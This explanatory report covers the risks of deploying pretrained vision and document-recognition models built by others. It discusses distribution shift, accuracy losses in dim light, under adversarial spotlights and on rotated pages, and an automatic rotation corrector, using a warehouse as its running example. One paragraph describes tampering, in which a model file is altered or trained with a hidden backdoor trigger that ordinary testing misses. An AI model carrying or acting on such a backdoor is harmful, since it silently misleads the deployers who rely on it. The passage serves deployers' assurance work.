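# Risks of deploying pretrained vision and document-recognition models built by others

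## What a deployer knows and does not know about a pretrained model

A pretrained model is a neural network that someone else has already trained and that an organisation uses as it is or trains further. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, a long list of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a large set of examples, so nobody writes down the rule by which an image classifier tells a crate from a pallet. Training a good network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing time, so most organisations that want software to sort photographs, answer questions about images or turn page images into structured text (document parsing) start from one that a company or university has already trained. The supplier is whoever trained, altered, packaged or hosts the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it and is responsible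 for the result.

Many suppliers publish their models on sharing sites known as model hubs. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best known hub, Hugging Face, grew from a few thousand models in 2022 to more than a million in 2024. The study examined 401 open-source projects that depend on pretrained models for their main function and found 381 different models, 136 of which were vision models. A developer can load a model from a hub with a line or two of code, much like any other software component. But a programmer can read the source code that determines what an ordinary library does, whereas a model's behaviour comes from its training data, and retraining can change it in ways that are hard to foresee. Programmers have also not applied their usual practices for libraries to models. In 236 of the 401 projects, the models in use were named only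 in the source code.

### Downloaded, hosted or sealed in a product

*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) defines third-party AI as any system designed, developed or deployed at least partly outside the organisation that will use it. For a deployer, this covers three main arrangements: it downloads the weights and runs them itself, sends inputs to a hosted service that the supplier runs, or buys a product with a model sealed inside, such as a handheld scanner.

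| | What the deployer can see | What it can change | What it can freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Weights, architecture, every intermediate value; seldom the training data | Anything, including the weights | The whole model, by keeping a copy of the file |
| Hosted service | Outputs, sometimes with confidence scores, and whatever the supplier documents | The inputs it sends and its use of the outputs; further training if the supplier sells it | Only what the supplier agrees to keep running unchanged |
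| Model inside a product | The product's results, often after further processing | The vendor's settings, and the camera and lighting around the product | The installed version, if the vendor lets customers refuse updates |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (sending inputs and observing outputs) from white-box access (weights and internal values) and outside-the-box access (documentation, data, development methods and the supplier's own test findings). Downloading a model gives white-box access but may give almost no outside-the-box access. A hosted service from a careful supplier can offer good outside-the-box access without white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that black-box results come from the actual system, so they are faithful to how it behaves,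 though only for the inputs and version tested.

A warehouse might use two pretrained models built by others. Staff photograph drivers' paper delivery notes with a phone, and a downloaded document parser turns each photograph into text and tables for the stock system. A camera also photographs every parcel, and a hosted image service returns a label such as "damaged" or "oversize". The warehouse holds the parser's weights on its own server and can rerun any page next year, but it has only an account and a price list for the image service.

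### Holding the weights is not knowing the behaviour

In one sense, the warehouse knows far more about its parser than about the image service, because it has the parser's weights. These fix the output for every possible page, so the warehouse can run the parser on any particular page and see the result. But the weights don't come with a description of what the parser will do on pages nobody has run. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." They describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands of how they do it, and they expect it may widen as models grow.

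Large language models can now work directly on the weights of other networks, which allows a fairly direct test of how much can be learned from the weights. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the complete weights of networks small enough that size could not be the obstacle, and let it run each network at most 50 times. When the weights alone determined the answer, Astra was right in all 448 instances. In one of these tasks, it had to find the number of steps after which a counting network's outputs repeat. That number was sometimes more than ten trillion, and Astra worked it out without running the network. When the answer depended on how the network behaves on real data that Astra had not been given, it was right in 514 of 742 instances. In the harder versions of one such task, it had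 to decide which of ten proposed repairs would restore a damaged image classifier, and it was right in 2 of 27.

These figures are already becoming outdated. Astra passed one of 15 photograph instances from the tasks where it had done worst, and its successor, Astra 6.2, passed 14. So reading is improving very quickly on small networks that process small images.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each, as plain text, with no way to run them. Opus 5.5 correctly inferred that one network's training had stopped after about three steps. But it mistook networks trained on photographs of fast food for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and it mistook a satellite-image classifier with 99.57%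 accuracy for an animal classifier. Most of these results come from single runs. They are consistent with the findings of Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) on networks that play simple video games. In that study, Astra recovered the layout of unfamiliar games from the weights but mostly missed what the actions did. The paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, calls weight reading a useful first look, but "not yet a way to tell what a trained model will do".

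Better readers may well close that gap, but another would remain because accuracy depends on both the model and its inputs. The parser's weights contain no record of how many of this warehouse's delivery notes arrive creased, or what is written on the creased ones.

### Why a test score does not carry over

Given an input x, a model f returns an answer f(x), which may differ from the right answer y. The supplier tests f on examples from a distribution p(x, y), and the deployer's inputs and their right answers follow another distribution, q(x, y). A difference between p and q is called a distribution shift. The model's accuracy under p, written A(p), is the probability that f(x) = y for an example drawn from p, and A(q) is its accuracy under q.

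A supplier's test measures A(p), the model's accuracy on the supplier's distribution p of inputs and correct answers, while the deployer needs A(q), its accuracy on the deployer's own distribution q. Without further assumptions, A(p) puts no limit on A(q). The model's answers on inputs that never occur under p do not affect A(p), so if q consists entirely of such inputs, A(p) can be 100% while A(q) is as low as zero. Accuracy can also differ when the inputs are identical, because the correct answers may change. If a warehouse lowers its limit for "oversize" from 120 to 100 centimetres, a model that applies the old limit will misclassify items between the two.

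Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved a stronger version. Imagine a deployer that knows p(x, y) completely and also knows q(x), the full distribution of its own inputs without their right answers. It still cannot work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier under q unless some assumption about the shift pins down q(y|x), the distribution of right answers for each input. Two common assumptions do the job:

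- Under *covariate shift*, each input keeps its right answers, so q(y|x) = p(y|x), and every input that occurs under q also occurs under p. The deployer can then reuse the supplier's test examples, giving each a weight of q(x)/p(x).
- Under *label shift*, each class keeps its appearance, so q(x|y) = p(x|y), and only the proportions of the classes move. The weight is then q(y)/p(y).

The two assumptions can give different error rates from the same data, as in a case that Garg and colleagues construct. The data alone are not enough to tell which rate is right, so choosing between them requires some knowledge of the site.

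Researchers have still built methods that estimate accuracy without correct answers to check against, and some do quite well. But the comparison in *ALSA* (2025) supports the theory, since a different method came closest on each of four shifted sets of small images. On one set, the best method's estimates were off by an average of 0.6 percentage points and the worst method's by 8.7.

Models that score alike on ordinary tests can behave very differently on other inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which 270 small networks were trained to judge strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One rule required equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also required them to nest properly. Every network scored at least 99% on ordinary test strings. On strings where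 the rules disagree, with the nesting rule taken as correct, one group of networks scored near 0% and another scored high. A buyer who saw only the ordinary scores would have had no reason to prefer one network to another. This is a toy task, and the researchers chose the second set of strings to separate the two rules. Patterns inside the networks did help to predict which rule each would follow, so inspecting a model's internals has some value.

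### One model, two kinds of light

Deployers are rarely as ignorant as the theorem allows. Suppose the warehouse's image service labels 98% of parcels correctly in daylight and 70% at dusk. If a share w of the pictures comes from dusk, overall accuracy is

0.98 × (1 − w) + 0.70 × w = 0.98 − 0.28w.

The supplier's test set has 5% dusk pictures, which gives an overall accuracy of 96.6%. At a site where half the pictures are taken at dusk, overall accuracy would be 84%, assuming the model's accuracy in each kind of light stays the same. That is 160 wrong labels per thousand parcels instead of 34.

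Now suppose the supplier publishes only the 96.6% overall accuracy. Even if the deployer knows that 5% of the test pictures were taken at dusk, the model's accuracy on dusk pictures could be anywhere from 32% (if it labeled every daylight picture correctly) to 100%. Accuracy at the site where half the pictures are taken at dusk could then be anywhere from 66% to about 98%. If the test set contained no dusk pictures, the overall figure would set no lower limit on dusk accuracy.

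A breakdown by condition is therefore much more useful than the total, provided each condition has enough pictures. In a test set of 1,000, the dusk figure is based on 50 pictures, so a measured 70% has a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. The deployer also has to find out its own w, because no supplier can provide it.

### Failure, tampering and later change

The dusk errors are *ordinary failure under changed conditions*. Nobody meant any harm, and the model works as well as it ever did. The changed condition can also be a mistake in the deployer's own software. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists several that happen when a vision model moves to a new system: the colour channels are in a different order, the image is on its side, or the receiving program reads a box's coordinates in the wrong sequence. The model keeps running and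 returns plausible answers. Having the weights helps here. An AI agent that could edit them, with a budget of 50 calls to the model, repaired 123 of 162 models with planted faults.

*Tampering* is a deliberate alteration of the model or its file. An attacker may add code that runs when the deployer loads the file, or train the network to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input (a backdoor). Testing on typical inputs is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the attacker picks a trigger that typical inputs lack. If the warehouse's parser had a backdoor, it could process ten thousand ordinary delivery notes without misbehaving.

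*Change after acceptance* makes valid test results outdated. If the warehouse tests the image service in March and the supplier replaces the model in June, the March results describe a model the service no longer uses. Downloading a model is safer only if the deployer fixes the version. Yasmin and colleagues found that 47 of the 401 projects they studied (12%) did so; the others could receive different weights under the same name.

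The best available count of AI failures comes from *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025), which found failures of reliability or robustness in 50.3% of 874 entries in a public database of AI incidents. That is a good reason to take ordinary failures seriously, but it does not show that tampering with a model or unannounced changes to it are rare. The paper's categories do not single out either one, and a backdoor that works may never reach a public database.

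### What assurance means

Assurance means finding out how far a system deserves trust for a particular use, and telling others. Powell and Oswald define it as covering whether the system does everything it should and nothing it shouldn't, whether it fits the deployer's values, and whether it is lawful and suitable where it will run. Assurance continues for as long as the system is in use. It does not mean removing all risk, and the people they interviewed worried that the word can give false confidence.

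Deployers need to distinguish a supplier's claims from the evidence for them. "96.6% accurate" is a claim, and the evidence for it would be the test images, their correct answers, the conditions in which the images were taken and the exact version of the model. Powell and Oswald complain that model cards, the summary sheets that suppliers publish with their models, usually mix claims with evidence, and that suppliers tend to promote their product when they should be explaining its limits.

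Half of the 16 developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed trusted the companies behind their models to have taken proper care, and some tested a model by trying a few randomly chosen inputs. In the accompanying survey of 86 practitioners, poor documentation and staff shortages tied as the most strongly felt obstacle.

For the warehouse, a claim worth testing would be narrow, for example, that this version of the parser reads quantities and article numbers correctly on at least 99 of every 100 notes that staff photograph indoors, upright, with their current phones. Those details about who takes the photos, where and how are the operating conditions, the written range of inputs and surroundings for which the deployer claims that the model works. If drivers start photographing the notes in the yard, the claim no longer covers how the parser is used. Such claims and their evidence make up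 an assurance case, which is a written argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

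## How changes in lighting cause errors

In the warehouse example, the image service classifies 98% of parcels correctly in daylight and 70% at dusk, although the parcels are the same. A camera records the light that surfaces reflect. The amount recorded at a point is approximately L × R, where L is the light arriving there and R is the share of it that the surface reflects. A classifier needs R to distinguish cardboard from tape, but it receives only the product.

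When the light is dim, L is small everywhere. *DarkEQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two resulting problems, a darker picture and more random noise relative to the signal. Much of the noise arises because photons arrive at random. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. With 10,000 photons, the variation is about 100, or 1%. With 1/200 of the light, the pixel collects 50 photons and varies by about 7, or 14%. The camera's electronics add more noise when they read out the sensor and round the result. Turning up the sensitivity brightens the picture but amplifies this noise too.

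### From exposure to pixel values

Image files don't store amounts of light directly. They use a curve that gives dark tones a larger share of the available values, so software that simulates dim light has to undo the curve, reduce the light and then apply the curve again. Park and colleagues do this in three steps:

x_lin = x^2.2

x′_lin = 2^(−ΔEV) × x_lin

x′ = (x′_lin)^(1/2.2)

Here x is the pixel value as a fraction of its maximum, 255, and ΔEV is the drop in exposure value, a photographic scale on which each step down halves the light. The steps combine into x′ = x × 2^(−ΔEV/2.2). A pixel of 200 therefore becomes 200 × 2^(−0.91), or about 107, after a drop of 2, and about 12 after a drop of 9. The benchmark uses five levels of darkness:

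| Level | Drop in exposure value | Light remaining | A pixel of 200 becomes | White (255) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 107 | 136 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 57 | 72 |
| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 30 | 39 |
| L4 | 7.5 | about 1/181 | 19 | 24 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 12 | 15 |

At L5, a file that stores whole numbers has 16 shades in each colour channel instead of 256. Two surfaces with values of 200 and 205 both become 12, and the edge between them disappears.

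Uniform dimming preserves the ratio of brightness between neighbouring surfaces until noise and rounding distort it, but shadows, glare and colour casts change it. The edge of a shadow creates a sharp change in brightness across the plain side of a parcel, which a classifier could mistake for a dent, and a phone held over a delivery note can cast a similar edge through a line of text. Glare pushes pixels to their maximum value, 255, and whatever was printed there is lost. Under a yellowish lamp, white paper has the pixel values of yellowish paper. Automatic white balance removes some of this colour cast, but a single correction for the whole picture can't be right for a parcel half in daylight and half under a lamp.

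### Vision-language models in the dark

Park and colleagues built their benchmark, since renamed DarkQA, to measure how darkness affects vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. It has about 9,400 question-image pairs, drawn from 3,911 views of 52 indoor scenes. The models choose from a short list of answers to questions about which room the picture shows, whether the room suits some activity, whether an object is present, what colour it is, and which object is closest. Each picture is shown in its well-lit original form (L0) and at all five levels of darkness, with and without simulated sensor noise, so the researchers could separate the effect of noise from that of darkness.

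The darkness is simulated, so it may not match real low light. Park and colleagues checked it against real photographs of the same indoor scenes in normal and low light. Plain darkening scored 14.8 on a measure of mismatch between simulated and real noise, where zero is a perfect match, and their noisy version scored 3.3. In overall appearance, the noisy version was only slightly closer to the real photographs than plain darkening was.

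They tested LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-8B, two sizes of InternVL3.5 (8B and 30B) and two of Qwen3-VL (8B and 32B), all of which anyone can download, along with OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o. Every model lost accuracy in much the same pattern as the pictures got darker, and noise made the losses larger. GPT-4o scored highest throughout. Random guessing would get 33.35% of the questions right, so a score of 30 to 35% at L4 or L5 means the model is getting almost nothing from the picture. At L5, some models did worse than GPT-4 did from the text of the questions alone.

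The errors were also lopsided. At L5, a LLaVA-OneVision model missed 89.36% of the objects present but reported only 4.96% of the absent ones as present. It answered "black" to 87.7% of the colour questions, although black was correct for 15.0%, and it called 67.0% of the rooms living rooms when 32.4% were. If the warehouse's image service failed in the same way, its errors at dusk would mostly be missed damage. The log would show fewer damaged parcels, and a manager could easily conclude that less damage was occurring.

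A second test used open questions with no list of answers, and compared GPT-4o with people:

| Share of answers judged correct | L0 | L2 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 72.4% | 66.8% |
| People | 85.1% | 74.2% | 50.7% |

People did better than GPT-4o on the brightest images but much worse on the darkest. Some of GPT-4o's score in the dark probably comes from good guesses about what homes usually contain rather than from what it sees. Still, staff can't reliably judge by eye whether a picture is bright enough for a model. The results also vary a lot with the form of the test. GPT-4o lost only about eight points here, but the same level of darkness brought some models close to chance on the multiple-choice questions. All of these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may cope better.

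Some evidence also comes from real nights. *EgoNight* (2026) pairs day and night videos, filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, so that scenes and actions match. It found clear gaps in model performance between day and night. INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, where 90 of the videos were recorded, reports that even leading models answered only around 30% of the 3,658 questions correctly. That figure reflects the difficulty of the questions as well as the darkness, so it doesn't measure how much darkness alone reduces accuracy.

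### Why brightening the picture may not help

Park and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by brightening their noisy dark pictures before giving them to the models, using four published programs (DarkIR, RetinexFormer, ZeroDCE and RUAS). Brightening raised accuracy substantially at L4 and L5 but lowered it at the milder levels, L1 to L3, where the models were already less accurate than on the well-lit originals. Park and colleagues conclude that brightening is not enough as a general solution.

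Brightening a dark picture can make it look better, but it can't recover detail that the dark picture lacks. A program can turn a brightness value of 12 back into 200, but it can't determine whether the original value was 200 or 205. It also multiplies the values by about 17, so an error of one step in the dark picture becomes an error of 17 steps in the bright one. Programs trained on example photographs make these errors less visible by smoothing the noise and filling in likely detail, but the smoothing may remove a hairline crack, and the added detail may be wrong.

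Brightness may also matter less to a network than to a person, because a network can scale up small pixel values by itself, whereas a person looking at a screen has trouble telling a pixel value of 12 from one of 15. That would fit the comparison between GPT-4o and people, though nobody has shown that it is the reason. Park and colleagues suggest another cause may be that brightening programs suit only certain levels of darkness. A program made for very dark pictures can overcorrect a slightly dim one and produce an image unlike any in the model's training data. A deployer who wants to try brightening should probably apply it only below a brightness threshold chosen by testing on pictures from its own site.

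### Ordinary changes in brightness

Most workplaces never get as dark as L5. A robot navigation study by Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026), in *LCLA*, is a better guide to everyday variation. They built a system that steers a simulated robot towards an object named in an instruction, and tested it under five levels of light in a room not used in training. The system relies on a pretrained image encoder, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other parts to use. Subedi and colleagues compared three encoders without changing their weights: CLIP, released in 2021, and its successors SigLIP (2023) and SigLIP2 (2025).

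| Encoder | Very low light | Low | Default | High | Very high | Loss from default to very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.8% | 63.9% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% | 8.7 points |
| SigLIP | 64.6% | 71.3% | 77.1% | 71.9% | 75.0% | 12.5 points |
| SigLIP2 | 70.9% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 84.8% | 81.4% | 9.6 points |

The percentages are the share of runs in which the robot reached its target. SigLIP2, the newest encoder, had the highest success rate at every lighting level. Averaged over the four changed levels, its rate also fell the least, by 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 for CLIP and 6.4 for SigLIP. Newer encoders were not consistently more robust, though, since SigLIP's rate fell more than that of the older CLIP. Each figure comes from about 360 runs and has a margin of error of four or five points, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

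SigLIP2 was more accurate in very low light than CLIP was in any light. A deployer choosing between them should therefore compare their accuracy in the worst lighting expected in normal use. The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor guide, because a model with low accuracy in good light has less room to drop.

### A spotlight chosen to cause failure

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, report far larger losses in models that take camera pictures and a written instruction and return movements for a robot arm. In simulation, they ran an automatic search for the spotlight setting that disrupted the arm most. Changing only the light to that setting reduced the success rate of OpenVLA, a model that anyone can download, from 84.0% to 1.6% on one set of tasks, from 64.8% to 11.2% on a second, and from 54.8% to 10.4% on a third.

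The 1.6% figure for OpenVLA comes from a search for the worst lighting setting, however rare, so it should not be read as the model's success rate in poor lighting generally. As with the warehouse's dusk pictures, the risk at a site depends on how often each kind of light occurs there. The 1.6% figure matters where someone might aim a lamp on purpose to make the model fail, or where even one failure would be unacceptable.

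For a smaller model, SmolVLA, Watanabe and colleagues also measured what happens when the spotlight's settings are random:

| Task set | Ordinary light | Random spotlights | Searched spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% |

Random lighting was enough to cause most of the errors, without any search for harmful settings. But the random settings covered a wide range, including strongly coloured light, so they don't represent ordinary workplace lighting.

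The gap between these losses and the navigation robot's 9 to 13 points in very low light has at least two possible explanations. One is that a spotlight, unlike a uniform change in brightness, adds shadows and colour. Another is that Subedi and colleagues had trained the part of their system that reads the encoder's output on pictures with randomly altered colour, contrast and sharpness, whereas this version of SmolVLA had no such training. When Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on randomly altered pictures, it succeeded in 78.8% of runs on the first task set under the searched spotlight and 79.4% in ordinary light.

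### What lighting training can cost

The retrained model had largely stopped using colour, because its training pictures had included every possible shift of hue and colour was no longer a dependable clue to anything. Watanabe and colleagues showed this by testing both versions on grey pictures. On the first task set, the original SmolVLA fell from 81.2% to 0.0%, while the retrained one scored 80.1%, slightly higher than it had in colour. The ordinary scores did not reveal this because the standard tasks rarely require a robot to tell apart two objects that differ only in colour.

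In one test, a real robot arm was instructed to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. In ordinary laboratory light, the original model succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials and the retrained one in 48.8%. In 90.2% of the retrained model's failures, the arm grasped the wrong ball.

Watanabe and colleagues then kept the random changes to saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but left hue alone. The resulting model succeeded in 95.0% of trials in ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight, compared with 21.3% under the spotlight for the original. On a harder task with red and pink objects, it succeeded in 82.5% of trials in ordinary light and 72.5% under the spotlight, though in all of its failures under the spotlight it grasped an object of the wrong colour. The remedy did much less for colour recognition in a second model, π0.5, which went from 47.5% to 51.3% in ordinary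 light, well within the margin of error. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that π0.5's original training had left it poor at telling colours apart, which further training of this kind would not fix.

If a supplier claims that a model is robust to lighting, the buyer should therefore ask how the model handles colour. If the warehouse marks fragile parcels with a red sticker and returned parcels with a green one of the same shape, it should test separately whether the model can tell the two apart.

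### Training a network to represent light

Training usually teaches a network to ignore lighting. In *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026) instead trained a network to represent lighting as well. They rendered views of a virtual house under ten lighting conditions and gave the network two outputs. They trained one to give similar results for nearby views of the same place in any light, and the other to give similar results for pictures in the same light, whatever they showed. The idea comes from theories of human vision in which the brain estimates the light in a scene and allows for it.

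The gains were small. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes of photograph, accuracy rose from 20.23% to 21.70%. Both figures are low by current standards because the network had learned from pictures of a single virtual environment. On ExDark, a collection of photographs taken in poor light, accuracy at identifying the type of lighting rose from 50.1% to 52.8%, but accuracy at identifying the objects rose only from 28.7% to 28.9%, which is within the variation between runs. So far, representing the light has done little to help the network recognise objects in poor light, which is what a deployer would want.

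Zhu and colleagues' other comparison may be more useful in practice. They repeated the training with simple edits to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma in place of rendered lighting, and the benefit shrank to within the variation between runs. They attribute this to the way real light interacts with the shapes and materials in a scene, which such edits can't reproduce. The same limit applies to testing. The warehouse can test the image service on dim pictures with little effort by darkening its daylight pictures with the exposure formula, but it has to take photographs under the lamp over the loading door to test the effects of that lamp's glare on the tape and the shadows between parcels.

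## How rotated images cause errors, and when automatic rotation helps

A quarter or half turn only moves each pixel of a picture to a new place, so software can reverse it exactly, whereas dim light destroys some of the information. But a delivery note on its side is still a different input to a network from an upright one, and the network may not have learned to treat the two alike.

### Why orientation matters to a network

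Many image classifiers rely on convolution, in which the network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. Because the weights are the same at every position, a parcel that moves to the right in the picture produces the same responses further to the right.

A filter is not guaranteed to give the same response when the image is rotated. For example, a 2×2 filter with weights of +1 in its top row and −1 in its bottom row detects horizontal edges. Over an edge with pixels of 200 above and 50 below, it gives 200 + 200 − 50 − 50 = 300. After the image is turned 90 degrees, each row contains one 200 and one 50, so the filter gives 0. Other filters may respond to the rotated edge, but the later layers learned to interpret combinations of responses from training pictures that were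 mostly upright.

Most vision-language models use a vision transformer instead, which cuts the picture into small square patches and gives each one a code for its row and column. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on that code by giving each patch the column code of its mirror-image position, without changing any pixels. When asked which of two objects was on the left, three models then gave the same answer as for a truly mirrored picture 84.3% to 93.2% of the time.

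Shifting the codes by half the picture's width flipped most of the answers. Part of this effect is plain disruption, because with only two possible answers, any disturbance of the codes will flip some. But the codes also carry direction, since random reorderings flipped 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points more answers when they reversed the order of the two objects than when they kept it. Rotating a picture changes both the content of the patches and the code paired with each piece of content.

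### Recognising what a rotated picture shows

A model may recognise the content of a rotated picture even if it cannot name the angle or predict how a picture would look after rotation. Of these abilities, recognition matters most to a deployer.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured the effect of flips, which are similar to rotations. Across nine downloadable models, flipping images vertically lowered accuracy on a general visual question-answering test by 10.3 points, and flipping them horizontally lowered it by 6.9. A severe reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6. However, flips also mirror the image, which makes text hard to read and swaps left and right. The questions and expected answers stayed the same, so some of the loss probably comes from expected answers that were no longer correct.

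Rotating images can reduce accuracy more in stronger models than in weaker ones. When *Seeing Across Views* (2025) turned the fixed camera views in a set of robot scenes upside down, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 18.73 points, the largest drop of any model. Weaker models barely changed because their accuracy was already low.

Rotation errors also depend on the kind of picture. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if two pictures showed the same object after a transformation such as rotation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on photographs but much worse on sketches and symbols, especially under rotation. Good results on rotated photographs of parcels would therefore be weak evidence that a model can read rotated handling symbols.

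### Naming the angle

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) showed models photographs at four angles and asked them to pick the angle from a list. Their benchmark, *RotBench*, has one set of 300 photographs and another of 50. People had removed pictures whose orientation is unclear, such as a tabletop seen from above. The angles below are counter-clockwise.

| | Photographs | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
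| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 300 | 99% | 51% | 5% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 300 | 99% | 69% | 93% | 19% |
| o3 | 50 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| People | 50 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 99% on upright pictures is weak evidence that it can detect rotation, because a program that always answered "0°" would score 100% on those pictures and 0% on all others. Qwen's 5% on upside-down pictures is close to that program's score. The other models recognise most upside-down pictures but confuse the two sideways positions. When Niu and colleagues asked only whether a sideways picture had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise, Qwen answered "counter-clockwise" for 270 of the 300 pictures turned counter-clockwise and for 277 of the 300 turned clockwise.

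Further training on 1,000 other photographs raised Qwen's accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%. On sideways pictures, whenever accuracy rose at one angle (90° or 270°), it fell at the other.

A voting method worked better for GPT-4o. The program rotates the picture by an additional 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, asks the model for the angle of each version, subtracts the added rotation from each answer and takes the most common result. If the original picture is rotated 90°, the four versions are at 90°, 180°, 270° and 0°. Even if the model gets only the 180° and 0° versions right, there are still two votes for 90°. With this method, GPT-4o scored between 80% and 88% at every angle, but each picture required four calls.

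The cause of these failures is still unclear. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) tested whether the encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, was responsible. They could recover the angle from the encoders' output to within about 3° on average with a simple linear formula, even for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which shows that the output contains the angle. But they fitted a separate formula to each picture and tested it on the same picture at angles left out of the fitting, so the result doesn't show that one formula would work on new pictures.

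Newer tests, mostly of rotated objects rather than rotated pictures, suggest that the weakness persists. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine downloadable models were 84.2% accurate at telling whether an object had rotated, but only 39.2% accurate at picking the right range for the angle, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. Hosted models did better but showed the same pattern. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports a very small test in which GPT-5.2 was shown an object before and after a 15° turn and named the direction correctly in only one case.

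### Predicting a rotated picture

A card that reads 106 will read 901 when someone turns it upside down. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 342 pairs of short strings that turn into each other in this way. Qwen3.5-VL-9B, a model released in 2026, read 96.20% of the strings correctly in either position. When the model was shown only the original string and asked how it would read upside down, it answered correctly 2.34% of the time. The best of the nine models did so 6.14% of the time.

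Every rotated string is also a normal, upright string, so the 96.20% doesn't measure how well the model reads upside-down text. Poor vision doesn't fully explain the low prediction score, because models that received the strings as typed text also scored much lower on prediction than on reading. A deployer can mostly avoid this weakness by having software rotate the picture and asking the model to read the result.

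### What rotation does to document readers

In *Seeing Straight*, Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025) built OCR-Rotation-Bench to measure how much rotation harms optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text, and to test a program that corrects the rotation. The benchmark has 897 English images (receipts, forms and computer-generated pages) and 966 book pages in 11 Indian languages.

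Each reader had to extract the company, date, address and total from each of the 347 receipts. Goswami and colleagues spread the receipts evenly over four angles, so a quarter stayed upright. The last column gives the estimated accuracy on the rotated receipts alone, assuming that the upright quarter was typical.

| Fields read correctly | All upright | Mixed angles | Mixed, then corrected | Rotated receipts only (estimate) |
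|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 49.06% | 24.06% | 48.99% | 16% |
| docTR | 64.54% | 15.63% | 63.11% | about 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.82% | 46.61% | 60.66% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72.62% | 68.16% | 72.26% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.10% | 69.67% | 70.10% | 70% |

docTR, a conventional OCR program like Tesseract, apparently read nothing useful on rotated receipts. Rotation barely affected how well Gemini 2.5 Flash read text, though it identified the angle correctly for only 39.55% of the English pages. Asking a model for the angle is therefore a poor way to find out whether it can read a rotated page. Goswami and colleagues think Gemini may handle rotation internally.

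A model that reads receipts well may still misread other pages. On the computer-generated pages of running text, Goswami and colleagues measured edit distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, divided by the length of the longer text. Rotation raised the edit distance from 4.67% to 33.65% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 15.33% to 18.66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Angles between the quarter turns are harder still. When forms were spread over twelve angles, 30° apart, even Gemini 2.5 Flash's edit distance rose from 11.93% to 39.33%.

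### How the rotation classifier works

The corrector is a separate network with about 304 million weights, built on the vision encoder of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision. For each page it works as follows:

1. It scales and pads the page so that the height and width are multiples of 336 pixels.
2. It cuts the page into at most 16 squares of 336 × 336 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole page at the same size.
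3. The encoder processes each square separately. It divides the square into 24 × 24 patches and returns one list of numbers per patch, plus a summary list of 1,024 numbers for the whole square.
4. The program averages the summary lists.
5. Two further layers turn the average into a score for each possible angle, and the highest score wins.
6. Ordinary software rotates the page back by that angle.

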